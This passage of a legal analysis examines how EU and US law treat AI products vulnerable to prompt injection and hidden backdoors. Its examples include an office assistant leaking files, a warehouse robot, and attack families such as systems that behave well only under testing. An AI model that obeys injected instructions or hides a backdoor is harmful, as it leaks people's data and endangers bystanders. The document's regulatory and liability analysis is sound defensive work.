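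Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. According to *FAQs on the CRA*, a non-binding document from the Commission's staff, products placed on the market before then have to meet its security requirements only if they are substantially modified later. For a smart television sold in 2027, an update that stops apps from crashing would not be a substantial modification, but one that lets the television control other devices in the home would be. If a manufacturer gave an existing office assistant the ability to send email in 2028, the assistant would probably have to meet the requirements too.

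The Act requires products to have a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. "Where applicable" and "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment", manufacturers must also sell them "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It counts as exploitable if it could be "effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions".

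#### The strict reading

On a strict reading, prompt injection meets every part of the definition. It is a weakness, manufacturers know about it, and researchers have used it against products on sale. On that reading, a manufacturer may not sell a product that is vulnerable to it. Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026) state the rule in this form in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, as a requirement to ensure that no known exploitable vulnerabilities exist. They summarize the rule in one sentence of an article on another subject, so this is weak evidence that they would defend a ban on language models.

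A reasonable argument for the strict reading is that the Act already requires an "appropriate level" of security elsewhere, so the rule on known flaws would add nothing if it only required manufacturers to do what is appropriate. A customer would also be surprised if a manufacturer could sell a product as "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" when it had publicly described a flaw in that product.

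#### The risk-based reading

On a risk-based reading, the words about the risk assessment and applicability are part of the duty, so the manufacturer must assess what an attacker could do with the flaw in this product under real conditions. The FAQ supports this reading, explaining that a vulnerability may be unexploitable because of the access an attacker would need, or because "compensating controls are already in place". In its example, an attacker can get past a smartphone's password check only by physically tampering with the device, perhaps with a laser. The manufacturer may conclude that nobody could reasonably do this in practice, and sell the phone with the flaw.

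The reasoning about lasers does not apply to the office assistant, because anyone who can send an email can attempt prompt injection. Compensating controls can still justify calling the flaw unexploitable. The Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw "of a product", so what matters is what an attacker can achieve against the whole assistant, including its mail server and permissions. If the server sends nothing without a person's approval, a malicious email cannot by itself cause a client's file to be sent through that server. But the control has to work in practice. Given Anthropic's study of its testers, a confirmation button that users see all day would be a poor reason to call the flaw unexploitable.

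The definition leaves open what it means to use a flaw "effectively". An attacker who cannot make the assistant send a file may still be able to make it leave a deadline out of a summary. On the broadest view, that is also an effective use, and no assistant that reads mail from strangers could legally be sold. On a narrower view, a use is effective only if it can cause harm that matters for the product's intended purpose. A slightly misleading summary of a newsletter would then be tolerable, but not one that omits an urgent referral from a hospital.

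#### Which reading is better

The risk-based reading is more convincing, partly because the strict reading could impose the tougher rule on the less dangerous product, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted. Under the strict reading, a low-risk newsletter assistant that customers install on a laptop would be banned, while a high-risk CV screener that runs on its manufacturer's servers would normally be outside the CRA and would need only the "appropriate" security of AI Act Article 15. Recital 2 of the CRA also describes the aim as products with "fewer vulnerabilities", though a recital cannot override the text of the Act.

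Under the risk-based reading, the rule on known flaws still requires a manufacturer that knows of an exploitable flaw to remove it, or make it unexploitable by other measures, before selling the product. An assistant that can send any file to any address in response to a stranger's email probably fails even this milder test. The two readings therefore differ less over that assistant than over one that only writes drafts.

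The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 supports a risk-based approach but sets a firm limit on it. Orrick reports that manufacturers may sell a product only if they have sufficiently addressed its residual risks, and that their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy and costs do not determine what is sufficient. If the available measures are inadequate, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functionality or intended purpose. For the office assistant, that could mean removing automatic sending or offering the product only for internal mail.

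The guidance also covers manufacturers that discover an exploitable flaw shortly before release. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), they may weigh the danger against a genuine reason for fixing the flaw slightly later, such as an upcoming release that fixes several flaws at once. This helps little with prompt injection, because there is no reason for a short delay if no fix is coming.

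The guidance is not binding. Freshfields notes that it was still awaiting translation before formal adoption, although Orrick describes it as adopted. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) predicts that the authorities that police the market will use it anyway. A manufacturer could reasonably rely on it when planning a product, but a court could still prefer the strict reading.

#### Two possible ways around the rule

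A manufacturer might claim that the rule does not apply to language models. The FAQ allows a manufacturer to treat a security requirement as inapplicable if it is incompatible with the nature of the product and the risk assessment clearly justifies this. The usual example is a product that must use an old communication standard to work with other equipment. The maker of an office assistant could similarly argue that language models by nature confuse data with instructions.

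The comparison is weak, since nobody forces the manufacturer to connect a language model to an outgoing mailbox. Even with the exemption, the manufacturer must deal with the risk by other means, for instance by limiting the product to "trusted environments" or warning users. An inbox that accepts mail from strangers is not a trusted environment, so the exemption would be of little use for email products, which need it most.

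Alternatively, the manufacturer could call its product a test version. The Act permits noncompliant unfinished software, but only for the time needed for testing and with a visible notice that it does not comply. AI companies often release agents as "previews". A preview that collects feedback for a few months might qualify, but one that customers pay for and rely on year after year should not.

### How the two laws overlap

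A downloadable CV screener could fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Article 12 of the CRA reduces the duplication. The screener counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of AI Act Article 15 if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the CRA's requirements and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer therefore cannot submit an ordinary software security file that ignores attacks specific to AI. Orrick expects that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how the two laws interact. That guidance could usefully explain what counts as an "exploitable" flaw in a language model.

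The warehouse robot also comes under the EU's Machinery Regulation. According to the FAQ, this regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and complying with the CRA does not automatically satisfy it. Section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. A stranger who plays a recorded order to the robot is making such an attempt. The separate controller that limits speed and distance is a good way to meet much of this requirement, because the requirement is aimed at preventing the hazardous situation and does not oblige the language model to recognize the stranger.

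### Reporting attacks on a flaw with no fix

The CRA's reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules. A manufacturer must send a first warning to the designated national security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The duty applies to products already on the market and, according to Lewis Silkin, a law firm, continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. It also covers flaws in other companies' components if attackers can exploit them in the manufacturer's own product, so the maker of an assistant should not assume that reporting is the model supplier's job.

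The Act requires a report only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in somebody's system without permission, so the mere existence of prompt injection does not have to be reported. The duty applies when a criminal uses an email to extract a client's files, but not when researchers attack their own test account.

The manufacturer's duty after the first report is less clear. If prompt injection counts as a single vulnerability, the manufacturer could report it once and leave later attacks unreported. If every malicious email counts separately, the authorities could receive thousands of nearly identical reports. It would be sensible to report each new route to a harmful result, such as a leak through calendar invitations after an earlier leak through links. The manufacturer must report a severe incident in any case.

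The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. If only corrective measures counted, a manufacturer could postpone the report forever when a flaw has no fix. Because mitigating measures also count, the 14 days can start when the manufacturer blocks the particular attack route or switches off the function.

The reports could also provide a count of real attacks, which the attack competitions do not. If the authorities published figures by type of harm, regulators would have at least a minimum count, though it would omit attacks that manufacturers failed to notice.

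Besides reporting, the manufacturer must address vulnerabilities without delay during the support period, which the Act generally sets at five years or more. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an unofficial guide, adds that a manufacturer that cannot adequately fix a flaw may, in exceptional cases, have to withdraw or recall the product.

### The rules for medical devices and vehicles

The CRA does not apply to medical devices or to motor vehicles covered by their own safety legislation. Both industries have long sold products with risks that nobody can eliminate, and their rules are more explicit than the CRA about what a manufacturer must do about those risks.

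| Law | How far the manufacturer must reduce the risk | Who usually checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems in Annex III | As far as technically feasible, and until the residual risk is acceptable | The manufacturer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | To a level appropriate to the risks, without known exploitable vulnerabilities | The manufacturer |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | As far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk | An independent body, except for most of the lowest-risk devices |
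| UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity | By proportionate mitigations for the risks identified | A public approval authority |

The Medical Device Regulation first requires safe design, then protective measures such as alarms for risks that remain, and finally information for users. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", but the regulation defines this to exclude reductions that would make the overall balance of benefit and risk worse. The duty is therefore less strict than it sounds beside the AI Act's "technically feasible". Suppose a device reads patients' records and alerts doctors to dangerous drug combinations. Text planted in a record could make it miss one. Limiting the device to fixed fields would make the attack harder, but the device might then miss an allergy that a doctor had described in a note. The manufacturer could justify reading the notes by showing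 that patients benefit overall.

This reasoning would suit AI products too, if regulators were strict about which benefits count. A medical device has to benefit patients, who also bear most of the risk. An AI office assistant saves the employer time, but it may leak the files of people who often gain nothing from it. It should therefore be harder for a manufacturer to justify a stranger's loss by its customer's convenience than to justify a risk to a patient by a benefit to the same patient.

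UN Regulation 155, which many countries use to approve vehicle types, requires the manufacturer to identify cyber risks and take proportionate measures. It lists measures, but if one is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must take another appropriate one. For approvals before July 2024, it also expressly required a manufacturer to find an alternative if a measure was not technically feasible, and to give the approval authority its assessment of feasibility.

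That transitional rule would be a useful model for attack classes without a defense. It allowed a manufacturer to omit a measure it could prove it was unable to take, but required a substitute, and the allowance ended on a fixed date. The rule fits AI less well in one respect, because a car manufacturer could usually expect an infeasible measure to become feasible in the next vehicle design, whereas nobody can give a date for a complete defense against prompt injection.

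### Can a law demand the impossible?

If a court adopted the strict reading of the CRA, manufacturers would probably invoke the maxim *lex non cogit ad impossibilia*, which says that the law does not compel anyone to do the impossible. The maxim helps only if compliance is impossible. The CRA sets conditions for selling a product and does not order anyone to build a secure language model, so a manufacturer can always comply by not selling. On this view, the maxim would not help manufacturers even if no product could meet the standard.

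In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained why such standards are nevertheless harmful. He listed eight ways in which lawmaking can fail, one of which is requiring people to do what they cannot. He compared the lawmaker with a teacher who asks more of pupils than they can manage. The teacher can still praise them for getting part of the way, but an official faced with someone who has failed to do the impossible must either punish that person unjustly or ignore the violation, and ignoring it weakens respect for the law.

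Fuller's worry about enforcement applies well to a strict CRA, since regulators would probably tolerate most products that contain a language model and act against a few. His point about injustice applies less well, because a company that may not sell an assistant can sell something else. Fuller accepted that people who use explosives can be made to pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were, because such a rule puts a price on an activity they chose. His argument therefore supports an explicit ban over a technical standard that has the same effect, but it does not show that a ban would be wrong.

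In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered the argument that a company can simply stop selling its product. Karen Bartlett had taken a generic version of the painkiller sulindac and suffered a severe skin reaction that left her nearly blind. A jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous under New Hampshire law and awarded her more than $21 million. The manufacturer could have met its duty under that law by changing the drug or strengthening the warning, but federal law prohibited both. A federal appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that the company could obey both laws by not selling sulindac.

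The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails if a company cannot comply with both federal and state law. The majority held that leaving the market does not count as compliance, because a company can always leave and the rule would then hardly ever apply. The dissenting justices thought a state could legitimately make a company choose between leaving the market and paying for the injuries its product caused.

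*Bartlett* does not apply directly to prompt injection. In that case, two legislatures had given incompatible instructions, and state law condemned a product and label that federal law had approved. No EU law requires a manufacturer to sell an assistant that can send mail without the user's approval. The obstacle to compliance is technical, and the legislature that wrote the CRA could openly decide to keep such products off the market. Nothing in *Bartlett* suggests that legislatures lack this power.

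The majority's reasoning is still useful for interpreting an unclear statute. If the option to stop selling always defeated a claim of impossibility, a court would never have to ask whether a product standard was achievable. A judge choosing between two plausible readings of the CRA should ask that question, and should hesitate to read a list of technical requirements as a general ban. The judge should hesitate less when the manufacturer could comply by removing one function, because the standard is then achievable and the dispute is only about how useful the product will be.

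### Are 36 attack families really unregulated?

Failure-First's *Zero of 36* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that the law demands too little. The project checked 36 families of attacks on robots and other physical AI systems against international standards and the laws and standards of the EU, Australia and the United States. It found that no jurisdiction fully covered any of the families. Three had partial coverage under the AI Act, and the other 33 had no specific coverage anywhere.

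The project's scoring scale makes the zero almost inevitable. A family of attacks counts as covered only if a regulation explicitly requires testing or mitigation for it. If a general duty might apply, coverage is partial. A law that required robots to withstand every foreseeable attack would therefore count as covering none of the families. But legislatures often write general duties on purpose. The CRA's recitals call for "technology-neutral" requirements, so that the law still applies when attackers change their methods. A statute that named 36 families might score well but be out of date within a year.

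Even on this scale, the figure of 33 looks too high. The project describes the New South Wales work safety duties as binding and enforceable, and they could apply to nearly any attack that makes a robot endanger workers. That is partial coverage by the project's definition. The Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attempts by third parties would also give many families at least partial coverage.

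Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the most relevant provision, names adversarial examples and data poisoning and requires measures against them "where appropriate". The project also misquotes this provision, saying that it requires systems to be "resilient to attempted unauthorised alterations" but does not name the attacks in question. A misleading sticker on a stop sign is a standard adversarial example, so that family of attacks arguably deserves more than a partial score for a high-risk system.

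Some of the gaps are real. The 36 attack families include AI systems that behave well only during testing, and harm caused by the safety mechanisms themselves. Article 15(5) is about attempts by unauthorised third parties, and both problems can occur without any such attempt. It is odd to call these problems attacks, though, and doing so increases the number of attacks counted as falling outside the law.

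The project also calculated that 1,421 days passed between the first documentation of prompt injection and the first regulatory framework to address it. It apparently counted to 2 August 2026, the AI Act's original start date for high-risk systems. Counting back 1,421 days from then gives September 2022, when the attack got its name. The amendments have since postponed that start date by 487 days for systems in Annex III.

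Failure-First makes a stronger point when it objects that the AI Act sets no pass mark for resilience and prescribes no test for it. A manufacturer could describe a robot as resilient because its model refuses harmful requests in writing, regardless of what the robot's arm then does. The project proposes that regulations state whether a test must examine text, actions or physical consequences, and that authorities review the test methods every two or three years. A standard could include both proposals without naming any attack family. For the warehouse robot, it could require a test that measures how often adaptive attackers can cause a collision or a crushed hand with all the product's protections switched on.

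## Who is liable in Europe for a flaw that nobody can remove?

Safety laws determine whether a manufacturer may sell the warehouse robot. In the EU, a worker whose foot it crushes would normally seek compensation under product liability law, which makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for certain injuries even if it was not careless. The EU has rewritten this law to include software. A manufacturer will rarely escape liability by arguing that nobody knows how to stop prompt injection, because the defense applies only if nobody could have discovered the flaw, and everyone in the industry knows about this one. But the new law covers only some kinds of harm, and usually not a leaked client file.

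### Which products and companies the new rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which excluded that day, and the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the old rules, even if the injury happens years later.

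An update that substantially modifies an older product, for instance by letting an assistant send email, can bring the product under the new rules, as is also the case under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA).

The directive treats software as a product however the manufacturer supplies it, so it covers an office assistant that runs entirely on the manufacturer's servers, which the CRA usually does not. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a robot maker builds a model supplied this way into its product, the robot maker is liable for the model's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it.

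A company counts as a manufacturer if it puts its name on somebody else's product or develops a product for its own use. The supplier of a defective component is also liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. A commercial supplier of the robot's language model might avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in the robot's design, for instance because the robot maker connected the model to the motors without a separate controller. The robot maker could not avoid liability to the worker by proving that the defect lay in the model, because it is responsible for the components it chose. No contract can limit what the worker recovers under the directive.

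### When a vulnerable product is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, whether it continues to learn, and which cybersecurity requirements apply to its safety. A recital confirms that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, but the worker still has to show that the robot was less safe than the public could rightly expect.

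Manufacturers may argue that publicity about prompt injection has lowered those expectations, and that perhaps nobody should expect an AI agent to resist every malicious email, just as nobody expects a kitchen knife not to cut. This argument has some force against a well-informed customer who chose an experimental product, but much less against a person walking past a robot, who has probably never heard of the problem. The European Union also states in a recital that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a warning in the manual about malicious commands will not be enough.

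A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A wide gap between two models' attack success rates would therefore not prove a defect on its own, but a court could consider it alongside other evidence, such as the manufacturer's decision to leave out a safeguard it had already developed.

### Proving the claim

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be difficult for someone who has never seen the robot's software, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents once she has made her claim plausible. These could include the results of the manufacturer's tests with adaptive attackers. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective.

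The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The CRA's requirements therefore matter for compensation. If courts read its rule on "known exploitable vulnerabilities" strictly, claimants could invoke the presumption against almost any covered product that lets a language model read untrusted text, provided the rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered.

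A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant can show that she has difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. Manufacturers may rebut all of these presumptions, but they will have to produce evidence about their own product.

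### Harm that an attacker helped to cause

The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the worker by blaming the attacker. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce liability for damage that a defect also caused, and the recitals specifically mention third parties who exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability. This matters because the person who played the recording to the robot may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

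The employer is also a third party. If it let the public into an area that the manufacturer had told it to close off, the worker could still recover full compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer might then seek a contribution from the employer under national law. Only the worker's own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce her claim. For example, a user who fails to install a security update may lose part of their compensation, but this is unlikely to affect a warehouse employee with no control over updates.

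### Discovering a flaw and curing it

Under the development-risk defense in Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". Litigation Letter's *Product Liability* quotes nearly the same condition from the 1985 directive, so the older cases remain useful. Neither version exempts a manufacturer that could discover a defect but not remove it.

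Manufacturers are judged by the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, even if they didn't have it themselves. The EU's Court of Justice set this standard in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). In that case, the court's advocate general gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer might not be expected to find. Research on AI attacks usually appears in English on public websites, so manufacturers will rarely be able to use this exception. A manufacturer would have a stronger defense if criminals had kept the attack secret, unless a competent researcher could have found it at the time.

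The new directive also changes the date at which knowledge counts. Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot in 2027, researchers discover a new attack class in 2029, and someone uses it to injure a worker in 2030. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product was placed on the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control, and a product stays within that control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The better view is that the 2029 discovery would defeat the defense, because the manufacturer could then have responded, at least with an update that slowed the robot down. A manufacturer might argue that the "or" lets it choose the earlier date. That reading would make the words about control redundant, because a defect that nobody could discover during the period of control was also undiscoverable at the start. The recital mentions only the period of control.

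#### Infected blood

Courts have disagreed about what someone must be able to discover. *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), decided by Mr Justice Burton in England's High Court, concerned 114 people infected with hepatitis C through transfusions of blood or blood products from 1 March 1988 onward, according to the judgment reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. Doctors already knew that transfusions sometimes transmitted this form of hepatitis, but at first no test could identify the infected donations, and Britain began routine screening only in September 1991.

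The National Blood Authority argued that the public could not expect the unattainable. Burton rejected this. He found that the public had expected clean blood because nobody had told it about the risk that doctors knew of. He considered it irrelevant whether the supplier could have avoided the infection.

He also rejected the development-risk defense. According to the headnote of the QBD report, the defense fails once the generic defect is known, even if the risk is unavoidable in the particular product. Otherwise, a supplier that could not tell which units were affected could keep selling a product with a known danger and leave the injured to bear the consequences.

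Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995, after a reusable mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. The bottle had a fine crack, and the bottler argued that no inspection could reliably find every such crack. The court held that consumers are entitled to expect bottles without such cracks, even if some cracks are technically unavoidable. The bottler could not use the development-risk defense, because the industry knew that bottles could crack and explode. In the court's view, the defense covered dangers in a product's design that nobody could recognize, not the occasional faulty unit.

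An Amsterdam court reached the opposite result in *Scholten v Sanquin* (1999). A patient had received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery. The donor's infection was too recent for the available test to detect. The court found the blood defective, because the public expected it to be free of HIV, but accepted the development-risk defense, because nobody could have discovered the virus in that donation.

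The Dutch judgment fits the literal words reasonably well, because it was the infected donation that harmed the patient. But it would let a supplier sell a product with a known danger indefinitely without paying for the injuries, as long as the bad units looked like the good ones. That is hard to reconcile with liability that does not depend on fault, so the English and German approach is more convincing.

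#### Prompt injection and hidden backdoors

The disagreement makes little difference for prompt injection. Every copy of the office assistant's model confuses instructions with data, so no defective units are hidden among sound ones. A manufacturer could reply that it cannot detect each malicious email, but the email comes from the attacker and is not a defect in the product. Even under *Scholten*, the manufacturer could have discovered the flaw in the assistant it sold.

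A model with a hidden backdoor is more like infected blood. Researchers have published this type of attack, but a robot maker that buys a model from a supplier may be unable to tell whether that particular model contains a backdoor. If the backdoor made the robot crush someone's foot, an English or German court would probably hold the robot maker liable, though a court that followed *Scholten* might not. Manufacturers have a reason to care where their models come from, since they may have to pay for harm caused by a backdoor that no test could reveal.

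A manufacturer may also admit that prompt injection was publicly known but argue that nobody had discovered a particular route, such as the messages to the user's own inbox through which Copilot Cowork leaked files. This argument should fail if the general danger was known. But courts also need to avoid defining the danger too broadly. If it were enough to know that attackers can interfere with AI, no AI manufacturer could ever use the defense. It is sensible to define the danger by class of attack, because a manufacturer can plan for all the attacks in a class together.

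### Whether it matters that nobody could avoid the danger

A manufacturer that loses the development-risk defense may still argue that its product was not defective. When deciding whether it was, some courts consider whether the manufacturer could have avoided the danger.

In 2009, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a BMW driver whose side airbags had inflated without a collision. He claimed that they had injured an artery in his neck and caused a stroke. The court required manufacturers to use safety measures that are possible under the latest science and technology and reasonable for the product. Following industry custom is not enough. If a danger remains unavoidable, the manufacturer must weigh its type, severity and likelihood against the product's benefit to decide whether the product may be sold at all. If the product may be sold, the manufacturer must warn users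 of the danger. The court also limited the development-risk defense to cases where nobody could have recognized the general danger, so a manufacturer cannot rely on it merely because the exact malfunction was unknown. The lower courts had dismissed the driver's claim, and the Federal Court sent it back for further findings.

The airbag ruling fits prompt injection better than the bottle ruling. The cracked bottle was a faulty unit that differed from the bottler's design, whereas an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email is working as its manufacturer built it. A German court would therefore probably examine which safer designs were possible. If the manufacturer had used all of them and the remaining risk was small compared with the benefit, the product might not be defective. The maker of an office assistant would find it harder to show that the risk was small compared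 with the benefit than an airbag maker would, because airbags save lives.

English courts have also moved away from Burton's view that avoidability is irrelevant. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the steel stem of an artificial hip had broken about three years after surgery. Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that, in deciding what level of safety people can expect, a court may consider how easily a manufacturer could reduce a risk and how doing so would affect the product's benefits. Every stem could eventually break from fatigue, and he found that this one was not defective. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), 312 people claimed that metal particles from their artificial hips had damaged the surrounding tissue. Mrs Justice Andrews agreed that avoidability could be relevant. She dismissed the claims because the evidence did not prove that these hips were significantly more likely to fail early than the alternatives.

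If courts consider whether a flaw could have been avoided, product liability becomes more like negligence, and injured people may again have to argue about what the manufacturer should have done. But it is hard to say how safe an artificial hip or a robot should be without comparing it with feasible alternatives. Burton's approach is easiest to defend for individual faulty units, because the manufacturer's own design provides the standard. For a weakness in every copy of a product, some comparison with alternatives seems unavoidable.

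The question of whether the danger was avoidable will not always favor the manufacturer either. A claimant only has to show that the product as a whole could have been made safe enough, even if no complete defense against the attack existed. For example, the maker of an office assistant can require approval for mail to new recipients, and the maker of a robot can install a separate speed controller.

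### The injured warehouse worker

If the robot went on the market in 2027 without a separate controller, and a stranger's recording made it drive over the worker's foot, she would have a strong claim against the manufacturer. Without the controller, the robot would probably violate the Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attempts by third parties, in which case a court would presume it defective. The stranger's involvement would not reduce her claim, and the manufacturer could not use the development-risk defense, because attacks on robots had already been published. She could recover her medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain if national law provides it. The manufacturer would also have to pay for her private phone if the robot crushed it, but not for damage to the employer's pallet truck.

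Her claim would be weaker if the manufacturer had installed a tested controller and the gripper then closed slowly on her hand. She would have to show that people are entitled to expect protection against this too. If a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes near would have worked in an ordinary warehouse, that would be good evidence that people are entitled to expect such protection.

She might not have to prove that her own robot was defective. In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13, 2015), a manufacturer had discovered that a seal in some of its pacemakers could deteriorate and drain the battery early, and that a switch in some of its implanted defibrillators could stick and prevent treatment. German health insurers claimed the cost of replacing devices that had not been shown to be faulty. The Court of Justice held that if products in a group have a potential defect, a court may treat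 all of them as defective without proof of a fault in each one. It reasoned that patients who depend on such devices are entitled to a particularly high level of safety. The manufacturer also had to pay for replacement surgery if it was necessary to remove the danger.

The new directive includes this idea in a recital, which refers to products in the same "production series". Copies of a robot with the same model version, controller and settings could form such a series, but the full range of products affected by prompt injection could not, because their safeguards differ. A judgment against one company's robot would therefore not prove that a competitor's was defective. A major update might also end the series. The recital gives life-sustaining medical devices as its example, so a robot maker could argue that its products should not be held to equally high expectations.

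A warehouse also could not use *Boston Scientific* to recover the cost of adding controllers to robots that have not yet hurt anyone. The court in that case allowed compensation for surgery as part of a personal injury, but an upgrade to a robot is a business expense.

### Money and confidential files

The directive usually does not cover the losses an AI office assistant causes. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, and data used for work even in part. It also gives no claim for pure economic loss, which is money lost without an injury or property damage, or for a privacy violation by itself.

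| Result of a malicious email | Claim against the assistant's manufacturer under the directive |
|---|---|
| A company's trade secrets leak and it loses a contract | No |
| A private client pays a false invoice | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A patient's psychiatric records leak | Not for the leak itself, but possibly for a medically recognized psychological injury |
| The assistant deletes a firm's client database | No, because the data were used for work |
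| The assistant deletes a private user's family photos | Yes, unless the user can restore them free of charge |
| The assistant hides an urgent referral and the patient's illness gets worse | Probably, as a personal injury |

The last case shows that software can cause physical harm even when it controls no moving parts. The manufacturer might object that a bad summary is information, which is not a product under the directive. But the patient's complaint would be about the software that hid the referral, and according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

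Most victims of the office assistant would need another legal basis for their claims. A person whose data leaked can claim under the GDPR, usually against the organization that used the assistant. That organization can sue the manufacturer for breach of contract, but the contract's liability cap may apply. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, and notes that the directive makes sellers of agents liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

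The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. The directive would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but national law would still have determined which losses count. In an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the resulting gaps and the case for new legislation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament is divided. A Green member argued for new rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is fair, but product liability law already covers the charger. A client who loses money after an assistant leaks a file is a stronger case for new legislation.

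### How far national law has followed

A directive has to become national law before an injured person can rely on it against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done this. Twelve member states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and the firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

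Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as having transposed the directive, but the list seems out of date. Lithuania's parliament passed its law in June, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its own on 27 October. The Irish government expected to meet the deadline, although Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft by 4 December. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

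The German law goes further than the government's draft by letting courts order third parties, including software suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose documents. This could help the injured worker if the robot maker bought its language model from another company, although the supplier may refuse to reveal its trade secrets. A supplier that wrongly withholds evidence may face penalties, but the court will not presume that the robot was defective.

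Countries may also restrict the development-risk defense. Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps an exception for genetically engineered products. A country that wants a new exception must limit it to specific types of product and show that it is proportionate and in the public interest. An exception for AI agents would change little for prompt injection, where the defense already fails, but it would matter for types of attack not yet discovered.

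Italy has added rules for AI outside the directive. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation, and the right to sue the liability insurer directly.

Northern Ireland must implement the new directive, but it does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old one. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes to treat software and AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), the Commission would keep the development-risk defense and introduce a compromise for claims that are exceptionally hard to prove. The defendant could accept the alleged defect and pay damages starting at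 50 percent, or try to disprove the defect and risk paying in full. A manufacturer with good test results would probably contest the defect, whereas one that had never tested its product against adaptive attackers might prefer to pay half. The Law Commission expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027.

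## Who is liable in the United States for a flaw that nobody can remove?

In the United States, a manufacturer may win a lawsuit by proving that nobody can stop prompt injection, because in many states a person who claims that a product's design is defective must show that a better design existed. A manufacturer gains little from the same proof in the EU. US product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, professors and lawyers, summarizes it in "Restatements", which are not binding until a court or legislature adopts them. The most important one for AI products is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998).

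### Does the claimant need a better design?

The Restatement distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A robot that leaves the factory with a loose wheel has a manufacturing defect. Prompt injection is a design problem, because every copy of the model works as its manufacturer built it. Under section 2(b), which the Supreme Court of Iowa quoted in *Parish v. ICON Health & Fitness, Inc.* (2006), a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. The claimant must ordinarily prove that such an alternative existed at a reasonable cost.

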